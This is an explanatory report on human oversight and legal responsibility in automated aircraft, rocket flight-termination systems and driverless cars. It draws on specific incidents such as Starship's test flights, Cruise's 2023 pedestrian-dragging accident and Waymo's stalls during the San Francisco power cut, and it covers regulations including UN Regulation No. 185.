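The final report, published on 20 May 2026, still treats anyone who can intervene during a flight as a remote pilot, even if they do so only in exceptional cases. On commercial flights, the remote pilot should have the same responsibilities as an airliner's captain. Some companies had suggested a new "flight supervisor" role for someone overseeing many automated aircraft. The Commission rejected this for now because it could not distinguish such a person from a remote pilot, and the existing role fits international law and makes clear who is responsible.

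The test is whether a person can intervene, so someone with working controls for 20 aircraft would be the legal pilot of all of them, even if they had time to attend to only one or two. If a shared radio network failed, that person would lose contact with all 20 at once but would still be the legal pilot of each. The Commission leaves the Civil Aviation Authority to decide case by case how many aircraft a pilot may be responsible for, and that number will strongly affect whether a person can perform the pilot's duties.

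When no pilot can intervene in a flight, current law requires the operator of a medium-risk drone to assign the pilot's duties to somebody. The Commission thinks this is unworkable for tasks such as avoiding a collision, since nobody could carry them out. It recommends that the operator be required instead to use an aircraft that can do them. The aircraft would have to avoid crewed aircraft, stay within its authorised limits, keep out of restricted zones and emergency scenes, and end a flight that had become dangerous. The operator's duty would then be to choose a suitable aircraft before the flight, which would require good evidence about its design.

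The Commission makes no firm recommendation for passenger flights of this kind, because too little is known about them. It considers giving the pilot's remaining duties to the operator, to cabin and ground crew, or to a flight supervisor who could not affect the flight but would be responsible for matters such as safety briefings and seat belts. It broadly prefers the operator, who could delegate the tasks but would remain legally responsible for the safety of the whole operation.

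The recommendations also cover what happens if a passenger becomes violent while the link is lost. A captain can authorise the restraint of a violent passenger, and the Commission would give a remote pilot the same power. If nobody can reach the pilot, cabin crew could use the captain's powers, and passengers could restrain someone if they reasonably believed it was immediately necessary for safety. Operators would also have to ensure that passengers could contact a crew member at all times, which would be possible only if communications still worked after whatever had gone wrong.

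The Commission also considered flights that switch between a remote pilot and full autonomy. It found too little evidence to recommend allowing them, but said that any rules should state who is responsible before, during and after each transfer. A lost link causes much the same sequence, but unplanned. The aircraft stops responding to commands, flies itself for a time and may then become controllable again, perhaps halfway through a turn or a descent. The guidance treats the whole flight as remotely piloted, so legally no transfer takes place, but before taking over again the pilot still needs to know what the aircraft has been doing.

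Compensation is simpler, because airlines and aircraft owners already have to pay for many deaths and injuries without anyone proving fault. The Commission expects this to work equally well when there is no pilot. Claims against the makers of faulty software are less certain, and the Commission is examining them in a separate review of product liability. The government has until May 2027 to say which of the aviation recommendations it accepts.

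## Rockets that end their own flight

Investigators thought Alauda's kill switch at Goodwood should have triggered automatically, because the crew needed too long to use it. Large rockets pose the same problem at much higher speeds. If one strays towards a town, something has to stop its thrust before its wreckage can reach anyone, so rockets launched from US ranges carry a system that can destroy them in flight. For decades a person on the ground gave the order, but since February 2017 a computer aboard the rocket has increasingly made that decision. On a flight that relies on the computer alone, nobody can order the destruction or prevent it.

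### From an officer to a computer

Under the old arrangement, radar and other ground instruments tracked the rocket and fed a display in the control centre. Phipps, in *30th safety personnel prove integral to automated system's integration*, describes how an officer compared the rocket's path with the plan and with zones it must not threaten. If the rocket broke those limits, the officer sent a radio command that armed and fired the destruct system. This scattered the propellant, so the rocket lost its thrust and the debris fell inside a controlled area. The FAA's guidance for launch companies, *Flight Abort Rule Development* (2021), also describes a simpler backup, in which observers watch the launch through wires strung across a frame and radio the officer if the rocket strays outside them.

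The autonomous flight safety system does the same work on board the rocket. Herman, in *Air Force Eastern Range innovates, expedites access to space*, describes a self-contained unit with redundant processors that uses satellite navigation and inertial sensors, which measure the rocket's acceleration and rotation. Before launch, engineers load the rules for that mission. In flight, the software checks the rocket's position and speed against these rules, and if the rocket breaks one, the unit fires the destruct system without waiting for a signal from the ground.

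According to DSIAC, a US defence information centre, SpaceX first flew the system in what the company's president, Gwynne Shotwell, called "shadow mode". The computer evaluated each flight but could not destroy the rocket, and the officer remained in charge. Air Force safety staff prepared rules for these flights and studied the data afterwards. Like trials of an incapacitation detector in a two-pilot cockpit, shadow flights reveal false alarms more readily than missed failures, because most launches go as planned. On 19 February 2017, a Falcon 9 carrying supplies to the International Space Station became the first rocket to rely on the system.

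### A boundary on the map

Many of the rules depend on the instantaneous impact point, the place where the rocket would come down if its thrust stopped now. One common rule requires this point to stay inside a fixed boundary.

Suppose a rocket is 50 kilometres up, climbing at 1,000 metres per second and moving out to sea at 1,500. If its engines stopped, it would fall for about 245 seconds and land about 370 kilometres further on, ignoring air resistance and the curve of the Earth. Instead, a guidance fault turns the rocket, and its engines accelerate it sideways, towards the coast, at 20 metres per second every second. Because the fall is so long, each second of this thrust moves the impact point almost 5 kilometres. After about 12.5 seconds the impact point crosses a boundary 60 kilometres to the side, although the rocket itself is less than 2 kilometres off course.

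The computer then fires the destruct system. Once the thrust ends, the impact point stops moving, although the fragments scatter around it. Until then, the impact point moves more than 4.5 kilometres per second, so a two-second delay carries it 9 kilometres past the boundary and a five-second delay 23 kilometres.

The FAA says a human decision-maker's delay is usually the longest in the chain and is hard to predict. An automatic system's total delay typically varies by about a tenth of a second, or half a kilometre of flight in this example. Some officers compensate for their delay by learning to act before the rocket reaches a limit. The FAA says estimates of an officer's delay should come from studies of simulated malfunctions and allow for noisy data and different kinds of failure; Boeing never gave pilots a comparable test for MCAS.

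Analysts position the boundary by simulating the fastest turns the rocket could make without breaking up. The boundary must be far enough out that a useful flight does not cross it, but close enough that debris from a rocket destroyed just beyond it lands clear of people. To claim that debris is contained, analysts must show with at least 97 percent confidence that all dangerous pieces would land inside the predicted area. The FAA also advises leaving at least ten miles between that area and the shore to protect local boats.

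The system needs a separate rule for losing its navigation data, because it can then no longer tell whether the rocket is on course. Firing at once could destroy a healthy rocket above ships and aircraft, while waiting could let a stray one reach the coast. Analysts usually set a timer in advance for each part of the flight. In the example, a rocket that turned just as the data disappeared would take 12.5 seconds to reach the boundary. Allowing for a two-second delay in firing, the timer could run for about ten seconds.

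### Decisions made before launch

These rules allow no discretion in flight, so people have to decide the difficult cases beforehand. In January 2018 an Ariane 5 took off in the wrong direction, which the FAA cites as an example of a working rocket with a programming error. Under the FAA's rules, such a rocket may continue if its new path would have been safe enough to approve as the planned mission. If not, the system must end the flight before the risk exceeds the limit. Analysts therefore have to assess a range of wrong directions before launch.

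Destroying a rocket can also be more dangerous than letting it continue. On some launches from Florida, debris could fall on Bermuda. The launch range sets a boundary around the island, which a rocket may cross only if its readings are within expected limits. Otherwise the system destroys it at the boundary. Inside the boundary, the system does not destroy a failing rocket, because the rocket is likely to put fewer people at risk by flying on. Rockets bound for orbit pass similar checks before they fly over Africa or Europe. Operators normally switch the system off before the rocket reaches orbit, so that an accidental firing cannot leave debris in orbit.

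Such rules contain judgements about how much risk particular people may bear. For example, the FAA generally does not treat flight over a sparsely inhabited island as a material increase in public exposure, so a rocket may not need to pass a check before flying over one.

Howard Schindzielorz, chief engineer of the Air Force wing that ran the Florida range, told Herman that the new system "essentially shifts the workload to the front-end of the launch process". Air Force analysts still wrote the rules. Under Part 450, the US regulations for commercial launches, a company that relies on flight abort must describe each rule in its licence application, including the rule's measurements and numerical limits. The company also gives the final approval to launch, the last human decision that can prevent an accident.

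### Separation from guidance

The flight safety system independently monitors the rocket's guidance system, which steers using its own estimate of position and speed. If that estimate is wrong, the rocket may head for a city while the guidance computer shows it on course. A destruct system that used the same estimate would not detect the error. Older US rules, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2012), therefore required an independent tracking source to validate guidance data before anyone used the data to decide whether to destroy the rocket. This protection is especially important because guidance failures typically turn a rocket off course faster than other failures do.

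Separate electronics cannot remove every common cause of failure, because the unit is aboard the rocket it may have to destroy. A fire or violent tumbling could disable both the rocket and the unit. The old arrangement was less exposed to this risk because the officer and transmitter were on the ground and only the receiver and destruct equipment flew. Part 450 partly addresses the problem by requiring the system to activate before conditions such as vibration exceed what it can withstand, if the rocket could otherwise break a limit.

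### How reliable the system must be

Part 450 sets the required reliability according to the harm a failure could do. It measures that harm in conditional expected casualties, the average number of people who would be killed or seriously injured if a particular failure happened. A failure that, once it happened, would have one chance in a thousand of seriously injuring ten people scores 0.01. Analysts calculate the score as if the rocket had no destruct system, use the worst foreseeable failure in each phase of flight, and exclude areas that the operator controls.

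| Worst-case expected casualties | Requirement |
|---|---|
| More than 0.01 | A highly reliable system, with a reliability of 0.999 at 95 percent confidence |
| 0.001 to 0.01 | A system that meets less strict standards |
| Less than 0.001 | No destruct system needed to protect against this kind of event |

A draft FAA circular in the Federal Register (2025) calls the middle category a "reduced reliability" system. This category has usually applied to remote launch sites and to rocket stages that fly only over thinly populated regions. A company can also avoid the requirement by showing that the rocket itself is reliable enough.

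Under the strictest figure, the system may fail no more than once in 1,000 demands. Showing this by testing alone would take about 3,000 faultless trials, so companies also rely heavily on analysis. The older rules, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), required a "predicted" reliability of 0.999 and a search for single points of failure. Even a system that meets the standard gets only limited credit in calculations of the risk to the public, because analysts must include the one case in 1,000 in which it fails.

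The old rules, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, applied the same figure separately to the ground equipment that sent the command. If the ground and onboard equipment each only just met it, the whole chain could fail about twice in 1,000 demands. That calculation started at the officer's switch, so it left out the chance that the officer would hesitate or misread the display. Automation makes the decision part of the system that engineers have to analyse, but their reliability figure still does not show that the programmed rules for ending a flight are right.

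### Starship, April 2023

On 20 April 2023 SpaceX launched its Starship rocket from Boca Chica, Texas, on its first full test flight. The rocket left its expected path as it climbed, and its flight safety system issued a destruct command. According to a letter from the FAA (2023), the rocket broke up only after "an unexpected delay". Fortune (2023) reported that Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, put the delay at nearly a minute.

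The software had responded to the deviation, but the rocket did not break up as expected. In the FAA's guidance, a destruct action is complete only when thrust reaches zero or the impact point stops moving, and the hardware normally accounts for less than a second of the delay. A boundary drawn for a delay of a few seconds offers much less protection if the rocket may stay intact for most of a minute.

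If the 0.999 figure had covered a prompt break-up, the chance of a failure the first time Starship needed the system would have been one in a thousand. More likely, the analysis was wrong about how the destruct system would affect so large a vehicle. The FAA's letter does not give the cause of the delay.

SpaceX led the investigation, with the FAA overseeing it and NASA and the NTSB observing. The final report listed 63 corrective actions, including more analysis and testing of the flight safety system, a stronger launch pad, changes to prevent leaks and fires, and additional design reviews. The FAA accepted the report in September 2023. Before another launch, SpaceX had to get its licence modified and show that it had carried out the actions directly tied to public safety. SpaceX said it had already upgraded the destruct system.

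### Later Starship flights

On the second flight, in November 2023, the booster broke up shortly after the stages separated. The upper stage continued for several minutes before its safety system issued a destruct command over the Gulf of Mexico (AmericaSpace, *SpaceX Achieves Successful First Stage Burn, Starship Separation in IFT-2 Test Flight*, 2023). The FAA required 17 more corrective actions, including changes to the booster's hardware and better fire protection on the upper stage (Fortune, 2024).

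The seventh flight, in January 2025, was a better test of the system's independence. Propellant leaks fed a fire in the upper stage, all but one of its engines shut down, and SpaceX lost contact about eight and a half minutes after launch, according to *Explosion of Starship Flight 7 traced to fires in rocket's 'attic'*. At that point the vehicle had broken no destruct rule. In a statement quoted by Gizmodo, SpaceX said the safety system later triggered on its own and the vehicle broke up about three minutes after contact ended, within the expected time. This suggests the upgrade worked, although the evidence comes from SpaceX's own analysis. An officer would have had to decide without data from the vehicle and would have needed a working radio link to send the command.

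Even so, debris from Starship Flight 7 fell on inhabited parts of the Turks and Caicos Islands. It injured nobody, and Patton (2025) reported one confirmed case of minor damage to a vehicle in *FAA Starship Flight 7 Mishap Investigation Closed*. Ending a flight reduces the danger but doesn't remove it, because no destruct system can vaporise a rocket. An explosion at high altitude also spreads the pieces over a larger area.

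Another Starship broke apart that March, and people saw the wreckage over Florida. Michigan Public's *SpaceX's latest Starship test flight ends with another explosion* (2025) reported that it was not immediately clear whether the destruct system had fired. The safety system can stop a rocket from flying further off course, but controllers still have to clear aircraft from beneath the debris. After these two failures, they had to close airspace with little or no warning, and one aircraft with 283 people aboard ran low on fuel, ProPublica found.

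By July 2026 Starship had made two successful test flights in a row, according to Scientific American's *SpaceX launches Starship on successful test flight* (2026). On the first, in May, the booster's engines failed during its return and the booster hit the Gulf hard, but AP's *SpaceX’s Starship rockets are grounded pending investigation after test flight* (2026) reported no injuries or property damage. A rocket that has lost thrust usually needs a different rule from one whose engines are still running. The FAA advises letting a rocket without thrust fall and destroying it at low altitude, so the debris spreads less.

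### What an officer might have noticed

The Air Force expected the system to respond faster than an officer and to work beyond the horizon of ground stations. It also expected the system to cover several vehicles at once, such as boosters returning to land, and to save money on ground equipment. The Air Force was promoting its own programme and published no measurements with these claims. The FAA's guidance on delays supports the claim about speed, and the seventh Starship flight supports the one about distance.

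An officer, however, could act on something no rule mentioned. Ranges with a human decision-maker usually have an "obviously erratic" rule, which lets the officer destroy a rocket that is plainly out of control even if it has crossed no boundary. The FAA considers this rule an important precaution against unforeseen failures, but does not let a safety case rely on it for foreseeable ones, because nobody can predict exactly when an officer would apply it. An automatic version has to use something measurable, such as how fast the rocket is rotating.

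Losing the officer's judgment matters less than it first appears, because a boundary rule does not depend on the cause of the failure. If an unknown fault sends the impact point towards a city, the system will end the flight just as it would for a known fault. The rules are weaker against dangers the system does not measure. An officer might learn of an aircraft under the rocket's path and delay the command for a few seconds, whereas the onboard system would have no information about the aircraft. But an officer might also hesitate when the rocket had to be destroyed, or destroy one that could have recovered.

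In April 2023, an officer watching Starship lose control might have sent the destruct command earlier than the computer did. But if that command had fired the same equipment, the rocket would probably have taken just as long to break up afterward.

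## Driverless cars, remote assistance and the 2026 UN regulation

Unlike a rocket or an aeroplane, a car can usually stop and wait for help. When a driverless car cannot continue, its software stops it, which gives the company running it time to find out what went wrong. Safety arguments for these cars rely heavily on that stop, because there may be nobody on board who can drive. But stopping can itself be dangerous, and the car usually needs a person's help to get moving again.

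### From fault to recovery

The driving system first has to detect that a component has failed, that the car is about to leave its operational design domain, or that the system cannot interpret the scene ahead. It then carries out a fallback manoeuvre, such as pulling over, which should end in a minimal risk condition. The last stage is recovery, when the car rejoins traffic or somebody takes it away.

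In *Automated vehicles*, Kröger and Brettin (2026) list almost 30 reasons why a privately owned driverless car might have to stop, including a failed power supply, flash ice, a lost radio connection and passengers who interfere with the controls. Some are events that no designer considered, and a system may not detect those at all. In a few of the failure sequences Kröger and Brettin worked through with other experts, the car would have kept driving in breach of traffic rules or its own design limits.

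Recovery after an automated stop has the fewest rules. Under EU law, a car may leave its minimal risk condition only after its own checks or an operator confirm that the cause has gone, but the manufacturer's manual sets the procedure. ISO 23793-1, an international standard for minimal risk manoeuvres, states that resuming the journey always requires human interaction.

If a fault has stopped a driverless car in a motorway lane, a remote operator could move it to the hard shoulder, away from fast traffic. But the radio link could drop halfway, or the fault could make the car swerve into the next lane. Kröger and Brettin conclude that an operator may have to choose between leaving the car in an unacceptable place and moving it at an unacceptable risk. They suggest limiting the operational design domain to places where a stop would be acceptably safe, which could rule out many bridges, tunnels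 and roads without a shoulder.

The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) distinguishes the minimal risk condition a car can attain from the one people should expect of it. The attainable condition allows for the limits of the driving system, whereas the expected one allows only for the rest of the vehicle and the surroundings. Suppose a car with sound brakes and steering stops in its lane because its software cannot find a lay-by 200 metres ahead. It has reached the attainable condition but not the expected one. The usual definition, in SAE International's standard, uses the attainable condition, so a less capable driving system has an easier condition to meet.

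*When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) draws on eleven reports of driverless vehicles causing trouble on public roads, most of them by stopping. In 2024, several cars in Austin, Texas, pulled over in severe weather and partly blocked traffic, including on a ramp. In 2026, another car in Austin stopped in front of an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting, and emergency workers had to steer the car away. The reports come from news stories, court records and public hearings, so they show what can go wrong but not how often.

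### The Cruise accident, October 2023

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driverless car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, was waiting at a red light in San Francisco beside a Nissan with a human driver. When the light turned green, both cars crossed the junction towards a pedestrian crossing on the far side, where a woman was walking against the signal. The Nissan hit her and threw her into the Cruise car's lane, and the Nissan's driver fled.

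The engineering firm Exponent, which analysed the accident for Cruise, found that the car had slowed only from 19.1 to 18.6 miles per hour when it struck her. Its brakes had barely begun to act. A car braking hard from that speed needs a little over a second and about five metres to stop.

The car stopped with the woman underneath it. Its software had detected a collision but classified it as a side impact, and it was programmed to respond by pulling over. It drove forward again, reaching 7.7 miles per hour, and dragged her about 20 feet before it detected a fault and stopped for good. If the car accelerated and braked evenly, the drag took about three and a half seconds.

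The car had also sent an alert to Cruise's remote operations centre. But the engineer Philip Koopman points out in *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles* that it did not wait for a reply before pulling over. Three and a half seconds would hardly have been enough for someone to open the alert, find the right camera view and order the car to stop.

The woman's legs were in view of one of the car's cameras throughout, but the software did not classify or track them as a person. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have known the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking. Cruise had designed the pull-over to avoid leaving a damaged car in traffic. Pulling over would usually reduce risk after a light side impact, but it is about the worst response when somebody is under the car.

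A safety case that treated the pull-over as a safe response therefore depended on the claim that the software could tell these situations apart. If it could not, the car should have stayed where it was until someone had checked. Waiting on a city street at night would have exposed the car to a collision from behind for perhaps half a minute, a small risk compared with moving a car that might have a person beneath it. In November 2023 Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how their software responded to a collision.

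Cruise's handling of the accident did the company as much damage as the accident itself. Cruise did not at first make clear to regulators that its car had dragged the pedestrian, and California suspended its driverless permits three weeks after the accident. In 2024 Cruise admitted submitting a false report to federal investigators and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi business that December.

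### What a remote helper can do

*Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) quotes the SAE International definition, under which a remote helper gives advice only when the driving system meets a situation it can't handle. The helper therefore isn't normally watching the car when a danger appears.

Even a remote helper who was watching would usually be too late to prevent a crash. A car at 50 kilometres per hour covers 14 metres a second, so a pedestrian who steps out 20 metres ahead leaves less than a second and a half to react. In that time, the video would have to reach the helper, who would then have to understand it and send a command back. A distracted driver inside the car may need about ten seconds to respond, which would also be far too long. A safety case for a driverless car therefore cannot rely on remote assistance to prevent an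 imminent crash.

A remote operator can still cause an accident. In January 2024 a Waymo car drove through a red light because a remote operator had given it a wrong command. A moped rider with a green light fell and slid, presumably while trying to avoid the car. Koopman notes that nobody reported an injury.

Mistakes like this are a new source of accidents, and a safety case has to include them. Suppose a fleet makes 100,000 safety-relevant requests a year, helpers answer one in 1,000 wrongly, and the cars' own collision avoidance catches nine in ten of those errors. The fleet would still make ten wrong moves a year. Nine in ten may be optimistic, because a car asks for help when it is unsure of its reading of the scene, and whatever made it unsure could also prevent it from noticing a wrong answer.

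Ma, Correa Jullian and colleagues (2024), in *Risk Assessment for Remote Operation of Level 4 Automated Driving Systems*, identified 20 hazard scenarios in a model robotaxi fleet, arising from equipment failures, human errors and unsafe interactions between people and vehicles. They stress the need for reliable and secure communication with the remote operators. They also make the fleet operator responsible for training and working conditions, which an assessment of the car alone would miss.

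### The San Francisco power cut, December 2025

On 20 December 2025, about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco lost power after a fire at a substation, and traffic lights went dark across much of the city. Many Waymo cars stopped in the road, and Waymo suspended its service. Tandon and colleagues describe human drivers swerving around the stopped cars.

The company said its cars could treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes asked a remote helper to confirm first. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. With so many lights out, a surge in requests created a backlog, and some cars waited too long for an answer and added to the congestion.

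This can happen quickly. Suppose, for illustration, that a city has 800 driverless cars, each needing help once an hour, and each answer takes 30 seconds. On average fewer than seven helpers are busy, so a team of 20 has plenty of spare capacity. Now suppose every car needs confirmation after each three minutes of driving. Working at full speed, the team can answer 2,400 requests an hour, which keeps only about 120 cars driving. Helpers are dealing with another 20, and the remaining 660 stand still, waiting more than 16 minutes for each confirmation even though no car has broken down.

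This was a common-cause failure. The power cut removed the signals the cars normally relied on, and because it did so everywhere at once, it also overwhelmed the people who were supposed to help. A power cut can also weaken mobile networks and slow the crews sent to collect stranded cars. A safety case that based the number of helpers on an average day and treated each request as independent would have failed to account for all of this.

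An earlier warning came in August 2023, when about ten robotaxis stopped together in San Francisco's North Beach district and blocked its narrow streets. Their operator, Cruise, blamed phone networks overloaded by a music festival.

One car can probably wait safely at a junction for a minute, but hundreds of cars waiting for 15 minutes may be dangerous, especially if a fire engine needs to get past. The remote helpers then become a human fallback, even if the operator claims otherwise in its safety case.

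Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution in its early days, and was changing its software so that cars would have information about a power cut and cross dark junctions more decisively. The change reduces the demand on the helpers but also removes a check on the cars' decisions. The 7,000 crossings are encouraging evidence that the cars can manage without that check, although Waymo did not say how many involved a helper.

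### Koopman's argument about life-and-death decisions

Koopman, who led the drafting of the US safety-case standard UL 4600, argues that remote assistants do much more than give advice. They may have to judge whether a traffic light is red, whether a shape in the road is a person, or whether a car can safely move after a crash. He asks readers to imagine that the Cruise car had waited for instructions, and that a remote assistant had told it to pull over and then ignored signs that it was dragging somebody. He thinks few people would call that assistant blameless.

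Koopman says the companies argue that because the remote assistant has no steering wheel, the computer is driving and is therefore responsible for safety. He objects that this allows an assistant to cause a crash without being answerable for it, which would give companies a financial reason to hire cheap, poorly trained assistants, possibly in another country. He argues that in a state such as Oklahoma, where the law holds the driving system responsible for traffic violations, nobody might be accountable for a death caused by an assistant's careless answer.

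*Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (2026) concludes that whether a remote operator is assisting or driving depends on the task, not on the design of the operator's workplace. A steering wheel is therefore a poor test, and a person with only a mouse and a screen might still be driving.

Waymo has replied that its helpers work like a friend on the phone. It says the car sends them a question, stays in control and can reject the answer. A commenter on Koopman's essay similarly suggests that a helper could be allowed to override a car's normal driving rules but not its basic collision avoidance. The car would then still brake for an obstacle if a helper wrongly said that the path was clear.

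This is a good answer where the car can detect the danger itself, for example with lidar, which measures distances with laser light. It is weaker for traffic lights, because a junction may be empty when the car enters it, and only the colour of the light shows that somebody else has the right to cross. In the red-light case, the car accepted the helper's wrong answer. The companies' claim that the car stays in charge therefore needs separate evidence for each kind of question that helpers answer.

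Koopman would prefer to hold the manufacturer responsible whenever the computer is driving, even if it acts on a remote helper's bad advice. If the computer cannot handle a situation, it should hand over completely to a qualified human driver. He advises against relying on helpers' personal liability, which could make low-paid staff scapegoats for faulty software. He also wants states to require driving licences, training records and logs showing who took part in each remote interaction. These measures would help a safety case as well as a court, because nobody can estimate helpers' error rates without records of what they did.

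### UN Regulation No. 185

On 24 June 2026 the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted two sets of rules for automated driving. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that approve each vehicle type before sale and recognise one another's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 sets out similar requirements for countries that belong to a separate agreement, including the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

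Neither immediately bound manufacturers. UN News, in *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, expected the rules to enter into force within about a month. But a legal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, still calls No. 185 a draft and gives countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, it will take effect around the end of January 2027. The global technical regulation becomes law only in countries that adopt it. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, explains in *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) that a country may decline if it gives its reasons in writing. NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance. It has proposed chapters on remote assistance and safety cases and is taking comments until July 2027.

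The central requirement is that an automated system must be free from unreasonable risk, judged against a competent and careful human driver. Under the draft technical regulation that Sidley analysed, the system's driving also "shall not cause a collision", and the system must try to reduce the severity of any collision it cannot avoid. The draft sets no numerical performance limits.

Manufacturers therefore have to explain what a competent and careful driver would do. Proposed guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, would let them compare the system with a model of such a driver, with data on real drivers, or with a description of good driving behaviour. The guidance does not rank these methods. This flexibility suits the wide range of vehicles and countries the rules must cover, but two manufacturers could both claim to meet the standard with results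 that cannot be compared.

The standard is also clearer about how a car should behave before a crash than after one. A rule against causing collisions, read narrowly, would not have covered the dragging, which was the worst part of the Cruise accident, because the Nissan's driver caused the first impact and the dragging was not a new collision. The competent-driver standard would cover the dragging if the manufacturer applied the standard to the whole event, since a competent driver would have got out to look.

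The regulation relies more on the manufacturer's organisation and safety argument than on pass-or-fail tests, according to the meeting reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems : Proposal for a new UN Regulation* (2026). Authorities will audit the manufacturer's safety management system, which is how it assigns responsibility, identifies hazards, trains staff and responds to problems throughout the vehicle's life. The manufacturer must also submit a safety case, supported by simulation, track tests and trials on real roads, and show that its simulations are credible.

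An audit of this kind could catch weaknesses that no track test would reveal, such as a company's failure to pass on bad news, but it is hard to carry out. In a September 2026 paper, the UK pointed out that some requirements in No. 185 have no corresponding instructions for assessing them. Japan has raised another difficulty with systems in which one AI model performs the entire driving task, from interpreting the camera images to choosing a manoeuvre. Investigators may be unable to find out why such a model acted as it did, or to reproduce an error, which makes it harder to support a claim that the manufacturer has fixed it.

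Each vehicle must carry a data recorder for automated driving. Under the proposed guidance, the data may be stored on the vehicle or elsewhere, but must be retrievable through a publicly documented interface. After a crash, the data would help investigators work out whether the system was driving and what it did.

Manufacturers must also monitor their vehicles in use and report on their performance. Crashes are too rare to reveal every problem early, so researchers are looking for warning signs in ordinary driving. Work presented by the European Commission in October 2026, and summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, tested possible signs on records of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving fairly well. Given one example of each, a ranking based on this distance would rate the crash as more dangerous about 88 percent of the time.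 Such a measure would not have warned of the Cruise accident, in which the critical error was a decision to move after a collision.

### Reporting an unsafe stop

The regulation specifies when a car must fall back to what the UN calls a mitigated risk condition, but not how it should get there or where it should end up. Proposed guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* calls for the car to be stationary with its parking brake on. Possible end states include a parking space, a road beyond the motorway exit, the hard shoulder and the car's own lane. A separate proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) would require a car leaving its operational design domain to aim to stop in a safe place and obey traffic rules, whether or not it is designed to have a person who can take over.

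A manufacturer must report a failure to reach this condition when it was necessary, but apparently does not have to report reaching it in a dangerous place, according to an April 2026 SAE International paper listed by GlobalAutoRegs. SAE notes that the regulation does not define an unsafe stopping location. It also concluded that a conflict with other road users during the manoeuvre need not be reported if the car reaches the required condition. On this reading, a car that stopped in front of an ambulance with its parking brake on would have reached that condition.

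SAE was interpreting an earlier text. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) records later changes to the provisions on fallback and data recording, but these probably did not close the gap. In a paper for an October 2026 meeting, the UK still listed as open questions how to define a mitigated risk condition and what companies must report after one.

Another reporting category may cover some unsafe stops. Manufacturers have to report performance problems that pose an unreasonable risk, and under the proposed guidance these include limitations that affect the system's ability to drive within its stated conditions. But the manufacturer would first have to recognise the stop as such a problem. If it classified the stop as a successful fallback, the authorities might learn about it only from a fire department or a newspaper.

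This omission matters because the safety case relies on the stop instead of a human driver. Its evidence should include how often cars stop, where, for how long and what happens around them. Counting only the failures to stop doesn't show whether the completed stops were safe.

The UK has also suggested rules for what a car must do when it doesn't receive the remote support it expects. Such rules would cover situations like the San Francisco power cut. A manufacturer would have to show that its cars could clear a junction, or avoid entering it, without that support.

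### The people European rules still require

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which sets the EU's own approval rules for driverless vehicles, allows for a "remote intervention operator" where the manufacturer's safety concept includes one. The operator can order the car to stop safely and can confirm a manoeuvre it proposes while stationary. After a stop, the operator can also tell the car to move to a better place at no more than 6 kilometres per hour, but may never drive it.

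National laws add their own roles.

| Rules | Who has the role | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| EU vehicle approval | Remote intervention operator, if the safety concept includes one | Orders a stop, confirms a manoeuvre at standstill or requests a slow move; never drives |
| Germany | Technical supervisor | Approves or selects manoeuvres and can switch the driving system off |
| Switzerland | Operator | Approves or selects manoeuvres; if the system cannot move the car, only a driver on the spot may do so |
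| United Kingdom | Licensed operator, normally a company | Detects and responds to problems on journeys with nobody aboard who is responsible for taking over |

Germany's 2021 law requires the technical supervisor to be a natural person but does not expect them to watch every car continuously, so the supervisor can no more prevent an imminent crash than a robotaxi company's remote assistant can. The law also requires the car to enter a minimal risk condition by itself if its radio connection fails. That keeps a car from driving on when nobody can reach it, but a citywide network failure could stop hundreds of cars at once. An uncrewed aircraft that loses its link can often continue along a planned route, and it might similarly be better for a car that is otherwise working to drive to a safe parking place than to stop immediately.

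Kröger and Brettin doubt that supervisors will always cope. After long periods with little to do, a supervisor may suddenly have to understand an unfamiliar problem in one of several cars, using data mainly from the car that has just failed. Bainbridge made the same objection to industrial automation in 1983. The problem is less serious for a car's supervisor than for a pilot, because a stationary car gives the supervisor more time, provided it has stopped somewhere safe.

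The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 relies more on organisations. One company, the authorised self-driving entity, is responsible for how the vehicle drives. On journeys without a "user-in-charge" (a person in the vehicle who can take over), a licensed operator is responsible for dealing with problems. The operator will need staff to do this, but the legal duty belongs to the company, so the Act largely avoids the scapegoating that worries Koopman. The government has planned to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027.

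Under the EU rules, someone who orders a driverless car to stop does not become its driver. The Law Commission's proposals for aircraft, by contrast, would give a captain's responsibilities to anyone able to intervene in a commercial flight. The EU approach is easier to justify for cars, because they must always be able to stop without the operator.

EU rules have also kept the number of these vehicles small. Manufacturers can register at most 1,500 vehicles of each type per year under an exemption for small series. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) lifts this limit first for cars that park themselves. These cars may travel at no more than 30 kilometres per hour in a parking area, where stopping is usually safe.

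### Crash records of driverless fleets

Waymo has published the most evidence from driverless cars in ordinary service. By September 2025 its cars had travelled 127 million miles with nobody at the wheel. The company calculated that they had about 90 percent fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities. Waymo chose the comparison, but US rules require it to report crashes to NHTSA, so outsiders can check many of the crashes. An earlier study with the insurer Swiss Re, covering 25.3 million miles, found 92 percent fewer bodily injury claims than for human-driven vehicles.

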